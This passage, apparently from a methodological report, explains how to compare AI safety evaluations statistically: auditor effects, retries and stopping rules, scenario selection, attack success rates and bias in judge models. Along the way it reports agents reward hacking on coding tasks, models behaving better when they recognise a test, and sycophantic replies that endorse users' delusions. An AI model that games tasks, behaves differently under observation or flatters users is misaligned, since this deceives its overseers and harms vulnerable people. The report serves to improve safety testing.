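Grok looks slightly worse than DeepSeek when GPT-5.6 Sol is the auditor, but much better when Grok is the auditor. The 0.9-point difference in the first row could easily be chance, so the data don't firmly establish that the order reverses. But the gap between the targets changes by 4.6 points from one auditor to the other, more than four times the standard error of that change, which is very unlikely to be chance. Grok audited itself in one of the four combinations, which may or may not explain this change.

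The material an auditor receives can matter even more. Slater and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a coding task that it can't complete honestly. When Grok audited itself, the average score was 1.32 if it had the codebase and 9.07 if it had transcripts and a description of a related test. Most of the increase came from the description, and the transcripts had no clear effect when the researchers framed the behaviour differently.

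Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, asked how much of the variation in safety scores comes from each part of an audit. They used eight scenarios about Norwegian safety and legal questions and ran many combinations of target, auditor and judge, ten times each. Some of the targets were copies of ordinary models without their refusal behaviour. The target accounted for 52% of the variation, the auditor for 28% and the judge for 25%. (These are partial shares, each calculated with the other two factors set aside, so they don't add up to 100%.)

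Much of the judge's influence should cancel when two models are compared, since a strict judge lowers both scores. Gautam and colleagues found that the auditor's influence doesn't cancel in the same way. A weak auditor doesn't press any model hard enough to expose a difference, while one that is too strong drives them all towards the worst score. When they used GPT-5 to audit much smaller models, the differences among the safe models collapsed.

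They also ran Petri 2.0 on the same scenarios. Its general score for concerning behaviour separated ordinary models from the copies without refusals almost perfectly, and the auditor and judge had little influence. This suggests that the score can detect large differences, but two commercial models are usually much more alike than a model and its copy without refusals.

### Retries

Suppose a model fails in a share p of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the auditor gets k of them. The chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the chance of k clean attempts in a row:

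P(at least one failure in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Attempts | 1% per attempt | 2% per attempt | 5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| 500 | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A headline such as "the auditor succeeded in 64% of scenarios" could describe a model that fails in 2% of attempts, if the auditor can retry. Retries also change how large the difference between two models looks. Failure rates of 1% and 5% per attempt differ by a factor of five, but after 100 attempts the chances of at least one failure are 63% and 99%, and after 500 the models look the same.

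Unequal numbers of attempts can hide a difference between models or reverse it. Model A, with a failure rate of 7.5%, would fail at least once in 54% of scenarios if the auditor made 10 attempts at each. Model B, with a rate of 22.5%, would fail at least once in about the same share of scenarios with only 3 attempts at each. An auditor that made 10 attempts on A but stopped after 3 on B would therefore make the two look about equally safe, even if every count in the report were correct.

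Equal budgets don't remove the problem entirely, because models' failures may be spread differently over scenarios. One model might fail in 5% of attempts in every scenario, while a second fails in 80% of attempts in a tenth of scenarios and never in the others. With one attempt per scenario, the second model is worse, at 8% against 5%. With ten attempts, the second fails at least once in 10% of scenarios and the first in 40%. Both comparisons are correct, so which model is safer depends on whether it faces users who ask once or attackers who keep trying.

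Real attempts are rarely independent either. A good auditor learns from each refusal, so its tenth attempt may be more likely to succeed than its first, while an auditor that repeats nearly the same request may gain almost nothing from extra attempts. The formula is useful for checking whether retries alone could explain a striking result, but not for calculating how the same auditor would do with a different number of attempts.

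### Stopping at the first failure

An auditor looking for a problem naturally stops when it finds one. If the first failure comes in run N, the tester may report one failure in N runs, or a rate of 1/N. For a true failure rate p, the average reported rate is

average of 1/N = Σ (1/n) × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = −p × ln(p) / (1 − p)

where the sum covers every possible run n in which the first failure could occur. For p = 5%, this gives 0.05 × 3.00 / 0.95, or about 16%, more than three times the true rate. A true rate of 1% becomes 4.7% on average.

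Failures that happen early by chance cause the exaggeration. In 5% of tests, the model fails in the first run, and the tester reports a rate of 100%. In another 4.75%, it first fails in the second run, and she reports 50%. About half of all tests still produce a reported rate of 7% or less, so many individual reports look reasonable even though the average is far too high.

Pooling many such tests can cause the opposite error. Suppose the auditor stops at the first failure in every scenario, and the model fails 50% of the time in half the scenarios and 1% of the time in the other half. The average failure rate is 25.5%. But reaching a failure takes 2 runs on average in the first group and 100 in the second, so dividing all the failures by all the runs gives about 2 in 102, or 2%, because nearly all the runs come from scenarios in which the model rarely fails.

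A tester who wants to stop early can decide in advance to continue until, for example, the third failure. If that failure comes in run N, 2/(N − 1) estimates the failure rate correctly on average. For a test that stops at the r-th failure, the estimate is (r − 1)/(N − 1). At a true rate of 5%, the third failure takes 60 runs on average, so early stopping saves few runs when failures are rare.

### Checking for significance as the results come in

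The tester might instead compare A and B after every few conversations and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 5%. If the models are equally safe, each comparison is another chance to find a "significant" difference by luck. With five equally spaced comparisons, the probability of at least one such false alarm is about 14% instead of 5%. With ten it is about 19%, and if she could keep testing and comparing forever, a false alarm would be certain.

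Five independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The figure for five looks is lower because each look includes the data from the previous ones. These figures apply to large-sample tests based on the normal distribution. In small samples, Fisher's test has a false alarm rate below 5% at a single look, but its rate also rises with each additional look.

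The decision to continue can have the same effect even when nobody calculates a p-value. If a tester sees 3 failures for one model and 9 for the other and adds runs "to make sure", but would have stopped at 2 and 10, the results have determined the size of the test.

### Choosing scenarios because a model failed them

Testers often try many scenarios on one model, keep the ones that produce failures and run those on other models. This makes good use of expensive runs, but it biases the comparison against the first model.

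Suppose model A has a failure rate of 7.5% and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of one scenario. The tester runs A once on a large number of scenarios and keeps only those where it failed. She then uses them to compare A with other models that are exactly as safe:

| Runs on the scenarios that A failed | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| A's original runs | 100% |
| A, run again | 54% |
| An equally safe model with the same weak scenarios | 54% |
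| An equally safe model with unrelated weak scenarios | 7.5% |

If the tester compares the other models with A's original runs, all of them look safer than A. If she reruns A, it seems to have improved greatly, although the difference is only due to chance. Even if she uses the new runs for the comparison, the scenarios were still chosen for A's weaknesses, so a model with different weaknesses looks much safer than it is.

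Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, provide a real example. They worked with chat logs from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. From these they selected excerpts of up to 20 messages, and eight researchers checked that each one contained the unwanted behaviour it was meant to illustrate. At each message from the user, they gave the conversation up to that point to a model and had a judge score its next reply. About 64% of the selected excerpts came from GPT-4o, so its new replies can be compared with the original ones:

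| Share of replies with behaviour that was | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, run again |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional, such as endorsing a false belief | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Relational, such as expressing romantic feelings | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

Each rate fell by more than 40%. Moore and colleagues say the drop was expected because they had selected harmful conversations. Selection is probably not the only cause. Another 26% of the excerpts came from unknown models and 8% from versions of GPT-5. The original chatbots may also have had extra instructions or memory of earlier conversations, or used slightly different versions of the model. The data don't show how much each of these contributed.

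Whether other models look safer than GPT-4o depends on the baseline. Every model that Moore and colleagues tested showed less delusional behaviour than the original transcripts, but one version of Grok 4.20 reached 70% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64%, well above GPT-4o's rerun. GPT-5.4, at 15.6%, was lower than both baselines. The rerun isn't a neutral baseline either, because the excerpts are mostly ones in which GPT-4o had already behaved badly.

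Petri can have a similar bias. Anthropic suggests that it can help to try draft seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to check whether a scenario works at all. But if testers keep the seeds that an older model fails and then include that model in the comparison, later models will seem to have improved more than they have.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

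Reports on adaptive tests often give an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the auditor obtained the unwanted behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions that together make it meaningful to compare these rates.

They call the first one conceptual coherence. Each observed rate estimates an underlying probability, and comparing the estimates makes sense only if comparing the probabilities does. A medical researcher would not compare survival after two years on one drug with survival after three years on another, however many patients there were. To check for the same mistake in a safety test, a reader needs to know what counts as success, which harmful goals the test represents, what the auditor was allowed to do, and how attempts were combined into one result per goal.

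Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear problem in a published comparison of two methods for getting past a model's refusals. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and the 31% came from a single reply to each. If each reply has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. Because the two rates measured different things, the comparison could not show which method worked better.

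They then tested two Llama 2 models on 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 replies to each request under each of 49 settings. The success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies varied much more. Under some settings, more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none, so the same model's failures could be evenly spread or patchy depending on the settings.

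In another check, they collected 50 replies to each of 160 requests without any special method. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 methods on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but much of that method's apparent success may have come from the number of attempts.

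The other condition is measurement validity, which means the test must measure the probability it claims to measure. A test can fail this condition if its judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another, or if some of its requests aren't harmful. Some of those 160 supposedly harmful requests asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten on political activities and found only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high "attack success rate" on such requests may partly measure how willing a model is to answer harmless questions.

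These conditions don't apply to tests that, like GAO's, only aim to show that a failure can occur.

### What an auditor's success or failure proves

An auditor that breaks every model can't help anyone choose between them. Kaur puts this in a formula, with two probabilities for a whole audit. Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure produces a failure in a model with a worrying level of risk, and q₀ the probability that it does so in a model with an acceptable level. If an audit ends without a failure, the evidence that the model is acceptable, in bits, is

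κ = | log₂ [ (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) ] |

As with clean benchmark results, each bit of evidence halves the odds that the model is worrying. If the procedure breaks 90% of worrying models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean audit provides 3.17 bits and divides the odds by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need roughly 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

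If the procedure breaks 90% of worrying models and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean audit provides 0.58 bits of evidence. If it breaks 90% of both, a clean audit provides none. The attack success rate on worrying models is 90% in all three cases. These values are illustrative and were not measured on real auditors.

When an audit finds a failure, it provides log₂(q₁/q₀) bits of evidence that the model is worrying. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, that is 3.17 bits. If q₀ is 85% instead, it is 0.08 bits, which is practically nothing.

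We can apply this to retries. Suppose a worrying model fails in 5% of attempts, an acceptable one fails in 1%, and the auditor has a budget of 100 independent attempts. The auditor will find at least one failure in 99% of worrying models and 63% of acceptable ones, so a report of "at least one failure" multiplies the odds that the model is worrying by only 1.6. If the auditor made all 100 attempts and recorded 5 failures, the odds would go up by a factor of about 62. Stopping at the first failure, or reporting only that there was one, loses most of this evidence.

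Counting every attempt this way is valid only if the attempts are independent. If an expert chooses each message after reading the last reply, the whole campaign counts as only one trial. For a second trial, Kaur requires a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

To estimate q₁, the tester needs a model known to have the problem (a positive control), so that she can check how often the procedure finds it. To estimate q₀, she also needs a model known to be acceptable, which is harder to find. Kaur notes that laboratories often build models suitable for estimating q₁ but almost never publish how often the procedure succeeds on them.

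### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave more carefully when it recognises that someone is testing it. If one model recognises tests more often than another, the comparison favours it. Suppose two models both fail 20% of the time when they take a situation for real and 5% of the time when they recognise a test. One recognises 60% of the tests and the other 10%. The observed failure rates will be

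0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5%

The first model looks considerably safer, although both would behave identically with real users. More runs would only make this wrong answer more precise.

Automated auditors leave many clues that a conversation is a test. Anthropic compared a sample of Petri's simulated user messages with human chats and found that the simulated users wrote "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Other clues came from the scenarios, such as dates that a recently trained model could recognise as out of date. In the pilot, Anthropic suspected that Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores on the more extreme scenarios were slightly too good because the model recognised them as tests, which makes its near-tie with GPT-5 even harder to interpret.

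For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tracked how often models' reasoning included a statement that they were being tested. These statements were much more common in recent Claude models than in Gemini 3 Pro, and least common in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic then made the audits more realistic by rewriting the seeds and having a separate model check each of the auditor's actions and send it back for revision if it looked implausible. Together, these changes reduced the frequency of such statements in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, compared with 21.7% for the rewritten seeds alone and 37.2% for the checks alone.

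Most models misbehaved about as often after the changes as before, which suggests that recognising the tests had not distorted the earlier scores much. But the models still said they recognised a test about half as often as before, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic has no firm evidence on how much the changes reduced this unstated recognition.

Greater realism can change the test in other ways. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the changes. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that the opportunities for misbehaviour had become less obvious and that some models had overlooked them. Slater and colleagues got a similarly ambiguous result when using a real codebase lowered the reward-hacking scores. The target may have cheated less because the task seemed more real, or the codebase may have made the auditor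 less inventive.

Anthropic later released an add-on called Dish that runs audits with the instructions and surrounding software a model has in actual use. This removes some clues that the model is being tested and makes it more like the product people use. If the target model recognises the test and the reference model did not, a clean result in Kaur's formula is weaker evidence of safety than the positive control suggests.

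### Why scripts are not enough

Fixed scripts also have a problem, because they stop making sense once a model's replies differ from what the scriptwriter expected. Suppose the sleepless man's seventh message begins "So you agree that they know who I am". That fits if the model has been agreeing with him, but after six replies urging him to see a doctor, it reads as if he hadn't been listening. The model's response is then weak evidence of how it would behave in a real conversation.

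DelusionEval has this weakness in a different form. Its users are real, but each model continues a conversation that another model helped to create. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this may put a model in a position it would never have reached by itself. For example, a cautious model might have redirected the conversation at the second message. The test can therefore measure how a model handles a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not how often it would let one go wrong.

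Some failures also become more common in long conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 messages to the conversation history, a model's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A tester can't write hundreds of messages in advance that will fit whatever the model replies.

Scripted tests also miss failures that nobody has thought of. In July 2026, Anthropic used Petri to search a wide range of simulated workplaces for harmful actions by agents, and only afterwards examined particular failures more closely. Adaptive tests are also closer to real misuse, because an attacker can adjust each message to the model's earlier replies and may succeed where a fixed set of messages fails.

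### Making adaptive tests comparable

At a minimum, every model should be tested with the same budget. Before testing, the tester should fix the number of attempts per scenario, turns per attempt and rewinds. She should let the auditor use the whole budget, even though many runs will then continue after it has found a failure. She should also report the results after one attempt, after ten and at the full budget, since the models' ranking may change with the number of attempts. Equal budgets don't ensure that auditors are equally skilled. In the Petri pilot, GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at auditing Anthropic's Sonnet models.

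To deal with that, the tester can have several auditors each test every target model on the same scenarios. With 40 scenarios, two target models and three auditors, this takes 240 runs instead of 80. If that is too many, she can divide the scenarios among the auditors, as long as both models face the same auditor in each scenario. This still takes only 80 runs, but each auditor covers just 13 or 14 scenarios, which makes it harder to judge whether the auditors disagree.

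She should report the difference between the models separately for each auditor. In the sycophancy test with a codebase, DeepSeek scored 0.9 points lower than Grok under one auditor and 3.7 points higher under the other. The average difference, 1.4 points higher for DeepSeek, matches neither result. Two auditors are also a very small sample of possible auditors.

Some models are unreliable auditors. Slater and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.6 Sol out of their analysis of harmful compliance because the service refused many of its requests as a possible security risk. In the Petri pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target in about 10% of audits. Slater and colleagues recommend a short trial with several auditors, which can reveal such problems before the main test.

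A simple way to avoid biased selection is to use one set of scenarios for exploring and a fresh one for measuring. If the tester has 40 scenarios, she can pick 20 at random, use them to improve the auditor's instructions and the definition of failure, and then freeze everything and run the other 20. Reworded versions of a scenario have to stay in the same half, because otherwise she would be measuring with near-copies of scenarios she had already explored. With half as many scenarios for measuring, the confidence intervals will be about 40% wider. She can make them narrower by writing new scenarios, but she should not choose among them by looking at which model fails.

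Sequential methods let a tester look at the results early without raising the rate of false alarms. The simplest method is to plan a fixed number of looks and use a p-value threshold stricter than 5% at each one. With five looks, a threshold of 1.6% at every look keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The largest possible test has to be about 23% bigger, so the 85 runs per model needed to distinguish 7.5% from 22.5% become about 105. Another common plan starts with an extremely strict threshold and ends with one of about 4%. It adds only about 3% to the maximum size, but the test rarely stops very early.

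If the tester wants to look after every conversation, she can use a test that remains valid whenever she stops. For two models on the same scripts, let n be the number of discordant scripts so far and k the number on which B was the model that failed. She calculates

E = 2ⁿ / [ (n + 1) × C(n, k) ]

and reports a difference if E reaches 20. E behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on whether A or B will fail each discordant script. If the models are equally safe, the game is fair, and a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5%, however often she looks.

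This freedom reduces the test's power somewhat. McNemar's test, used once at the end, can find a significant difference when B loses all 6 discordant scripts. For the same result, E is 64/7, or about 9, which is too low to stop, so the tester has to continue. B would need to lose 8 out of 8, which gives an E of 256/9, or about 28. If A loses one of the discordant scripts, McNemar's test needs 9 discordant scripts in total and the test based on E needs 12.

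Comparisons that stop early exaggerate the size of the difference on average, for the same reason that significant results from small tests do, and neither kind of sequential test corrects for this. The tester should report the stopping rule along with the result. If the size of the difference matters, she should also run a further set of scripts, fixing the number in advance.

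## Errors made by the judge that scores the transcripts

The calculations so far treat the judge's verdicts as correct. But a judge, whether a person or a language model as in Petri, can miss a failure or flag a run where nothing went wrong. A few such mistakes are enough to change a comparison of 3 failures with 9.

### How errors change the observed rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean runs that it passes. If a model's true failure rate is p, the judge will on average flag this share of its runs:

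flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first part consists of real failures and the rest of false alarms. For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the invented models would look like this:

model A: 0.90 × 7.5% + 0.05 × 92.5% = 11.4%

model B: 0.90 × 22.5% + 0.05 × 77.5% = 24.1%

B's true failure rate is three times A's, but the judge's errors make it look only about twice as high. The difference between the two rates shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 12.8, because the errors multiply it by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.85. With 40 runs each, the judge would typically flag 5 of A's runs and 10 of B's, and Fisher's test would give a p-value of 25% instead of the 11% expected without judge errors.

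When failures are rare, false alarms distort the rate more than missed failures do, because the judge has many more clean runs to misclassify. Lowering the judge's sensitivity to 80% would reduce the share of A's runs it flags only from 11.4% to 10.6%, but lowering its specificity to 85% would raise that share to 20.6%. With the original judge, a model that never failed would still have at least one run flagged in 87% of 40-run tests.

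### When the judge errs more on one model

If the judge makes the same kinds of error at the same rates on both models, the measured difference between them shrinks. If its error rates differ between the models, it can create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose two models both fail 7.5% of the time, but one writes in a style that lowers the judge's specificity from 95% to 85%. They will appear to fail 11.4% and 20.6% of the time. More runs make this worse, because they narrow the intervals around the wrong values. With about 240 runs per model, the tester would have an 80% chance of finding a "significant" difference between two equally safe models.

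Style can have this effect in practice. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety in audio language models, people labelled 500 responses without seeing the model judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 43 harmless responses as unsafe and missed only 3 unsafe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then added something related but harmless, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. A model that refuses in one sentence would avoid these false alarms and look safer.

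Other judges are too lenient. In a check of 400 responses for *IndicSafe* (2026), which tests safety in South Asian languages, the judge missed 33 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 15 harmless ones. Readers therefore can't assume that a model judge is always too strict or always too lenient.

A judge's high overall agreement rate can hide differences in its error rate between kinds of prompt. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied which follow-up prompts led six models to make unsupported claims about invented cities, films and scientists. The automatic scorer agreed with reference labels on 92.4% of 288 responses, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. These rates came from only 164 clean responses, and chance could explain the variation (p = 0.105).

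A second check, on 300 matched cases, gives stronger evidence. According to the automatic scorer, one prompt raised the share of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt. With the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, so by that measure the scorer overstated it by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Crayton compared prompts, not models, but a difference between models is calculated the same way. The reference labels also came from a language model, so the check shows that two automatic scorers disagree about the difference but doesn't show which one is right.

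### Correcting the rate

If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, she can solve the first formula for p. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the result in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For model A this gives (0.114 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 7.5%. If the flagged share is lower than the false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative, so the tester reports zero.

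Usually she has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from transcripts that people have labelled by hand, and these estimates are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Write q for the flagged share, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, n for the number of runs, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled failures and labelled clean runs. The standard error is approximately

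SE = √( q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Their full formula also includes small-sample adjustments similar to those in the Wilson interval. The table shows the formula's results for model A, assuming that a fifth of the labelled transcripts are real failures and that the judge again correctly scores 90% of the failures and 95% of the clean runs.

| Runs flagged | 95% interval without correction | Corrected, judge's error rates known exactly | Corrected with 100 labels | Corrected with 1,000 labels |
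|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 40 | 5.5% to 26.1% | 0% to 25.4% | 0% to 26.8% | 0% to 25.5% |
| 114 of 1,000 | 9.6% to 13.5% | 5.4% to 10.0% | 0% to 13.2% | 4.7% to 10.5% |

With 1,000 runs, the uncorrected interval is narrow and excludes the true rate of 7.5%. Correcting it with 100 labels produces an interval that includes the true rate but is almost three times as wide as it would be if the judge's error rates were known. With 40 runs, the number of labels has little effect on the interval's width because most of the uncertainty comes from the runs.

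Crayton's correction can leave a difference very uncertain when the labelled sample is small. With 48 labelled responses per prompt, it reduced one difference from 11.3 to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

These formulas assume independent runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, handled grouped data with a bootstrap. Each of the 10,000 rounds resampled whole papers, redrew the judge's sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94), and repeated the correction. A safety tester could do the same by resampling whole scenarios.

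Lee and colleagues also asked when correcting the judge's scores gives a more precise estimate than reporting the failure share in the transcripts that people labelled. For model A and the invented judge, their formula implies that a random sample of hand-labelled transcripts would be about as precise on its own as it would be if used to correct an unlimited number of judged runs. None of the seven judges they tested on one set of human preferences was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although a judge did so on an easier task. For a comparison of 40 runs with 40, reading all 80 transcripts makes more sense than correcting a judge's scores.

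### Why each model needs its own correction

To save work, a tester might estimate the judge's error rates on one model and use them for both. In the example of two equally safe models, the second would then have a corrected failure rate of (0.206 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 18.4%. This correction would increase the false difference from 9 percentage points to 11.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. The study compared the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these differences:

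| Method | Estimated difference (Gemma minus Qwen) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated separately for each model | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Applying the same correction to both models made the wrong answer more extreme, because sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than flagging answers at random. Correcting each model separately meant dividing by these values, which were so small that the result was useless.

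PPI++ starts from the share measured on the hand-labelled runs and adjusts it by comparing the judge's verdicts on all runs with those on the labelled ones. The adjustment gets less weight when the judge is poor, so the method then relies more on the human labels. Here its estimate had the right direction, but its interval missed the true difference. In mathematics, where the models were practically tied, it gave a difference close to zero, while the raw verdicts and the shared correction both wrongly put Qwen ahead. The shared correction was wrong even though the data did not show that the judge's quality differed between the models. Fiedler therefore treats checks for such a difference as warning signals and not as proof that one correction is enough for both models.

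### Favouritism towards related models

A model judge may be more lenient towards its own answers or towards those of models from the same developer. This leniency is hard to measure because those answers may deserve their higher scores.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) choose between pairs of answers, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own answers. With the answers held fixed, each family got more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The figure was 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi. The researchers also compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, but this measure mostly followed the quality of the answers. It made Qwen seem strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not biased at all.

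Judges can also favour their own output when they answer yes or no to specific criteria, as they would in a failure count. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges. On criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas", some judges were clearly more likely to mark a failed criterion as passed in their own output than in output from unrelated models. On a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness. Criteria that describe something bad were more vulnerable to this bias than those that describe something good. This is a concern for safety tests, which usually define a failure by describing something bad.

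Not all judges have this bias. In the medical test, the Llama judges showed no preference for their own family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges with human ratings of more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B was harder on its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that all eight of its judges favoured their own answers on medical questions, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than outside judges did.

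Most of this evidence concerns the quality of answers, and the results on safety are mixed. In a check for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a Gemini judge rated Gemini 3 Pro safe in 26% of cases and GPT-4o rated it safe in 18%, while both judges rated Claude safe in 40%. These percentages are consistent with 50 responses per model, in which case the two judges' totals for Gemini 3 Pro would differ by four responses. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong sign that judges are lenient towards models from their own family.

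*MHSafeEval* (2026) didn't find that judges favoured models from their own family in mental-health conversations either, but its two judges agreed on only about 60% of the verdicts for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5. That much disagreement is a bigger problem than favouritism, and agreement rates can't show which judge was more lenient.

### Twelve wordings of one judge's instructions

A judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, April 2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged each response under 12 different prompts.

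The 12 prompts told the judge to assess a response either claim by claim or as a whole, and either described the judge as an expert or did not. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific information that someone could act on to carry out the harmful behaviour.

| Target model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
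| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of this variation came from wording alone. Rephrasing a prompt without changing its type shifted a model's rate by up to 20.1 points.

The rankings changed much less than the rates, because a stricter wording usually raised most models' rates together. Zhang measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.89 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96). Six models form 15 pairs, so two wordings disagreed on the order of fewer than one pair on average.

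The wordings disagreed mainly about models in the middle of the ranking. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine wordings, a lower one under two and the same rate under one. Zhang also resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two wordings ranked a pair of models in opposite orders. This happened in 83.6% of the resamples for GLM-5 and Sonnet, and in 67.9% for Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet. One unusual wording out of 12 is enough to count as a reversal, so these percentages are not the chance that a ranking is wrong.

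DeepSeek's last place was clearly stable. Zhang describes MiniMax's first place as stable too, but the evidence for that is weaker. MiniMax had the lowest rate, or tied for it, under every wording in the original data, yet its order relative to GPT-4.1 was inconsistent in 51.5% of the redraws. An interval for a model's rank that accounts only for the choice of requests would miss the uncertainty from wording.

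The effect also depended heavily on the type of request. For copyright, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across wordings, compared with 5.4 points for misinformation, 4.3 for chemical and biological harm, and none for harassment. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so it could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six models' average rate moved. Judges may have trouble deciding whether a paraphrased song lyric is harmful, but that is weak evidence of how they would score help with a weapon.

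The study has no human labels, so it can't show which wording was most accurate. It collected only one response per request, so it also can't show how much the rankings would change if the models answered again. It used the same judge for every prompt, so it doesn't show whether other judges are as sensitive to wording. That judge was also one of the six models under test. A second comparison of the same size used three judges and found less agreement between rankings (0.74), but each judge received different prompts, so the effect of the judge can't be separated from the effect of the wording.

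### How to score a small comparison

The tester should write down what counts as a failure before the first run, with examples of borderline replies. For the sleepless man, these could include "that sounds frightening" and a reply that first questions his belief and later accepts it. She should then check that the judge applies her definition. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found that the 13 judges they tested rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their prior standard. She should also fix the judge's prompt in advance, then score the transcripts again with one or two other wordings to see whether the difference between the models remains.

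Before scoring, the researcher should remove the names of the models and their developers and shuffle all the transcripts together. This prevents a human reader from going easier on a favourite company. It works less well for a model judge, which may recognise its own style without a name. If the judge compares two answers directly, it should see them in both orders, because the judges that Awuni and colleagues tested chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order was reversed.

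Using judges from several developers reduces favouritism, although Pombal and colleagues found that even a majority vote of five judges did not remove it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used one judge from Meta and one from OpenAI, and calculated a separate result for each before averaging. The separate results are worth publishing too, because an average can hide a judge's bias towards one model. The tester also has to report missing verdicts. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test on human rights, a safety filter blocked one judge from scoring a disproportionate share of the cases that contained violations.

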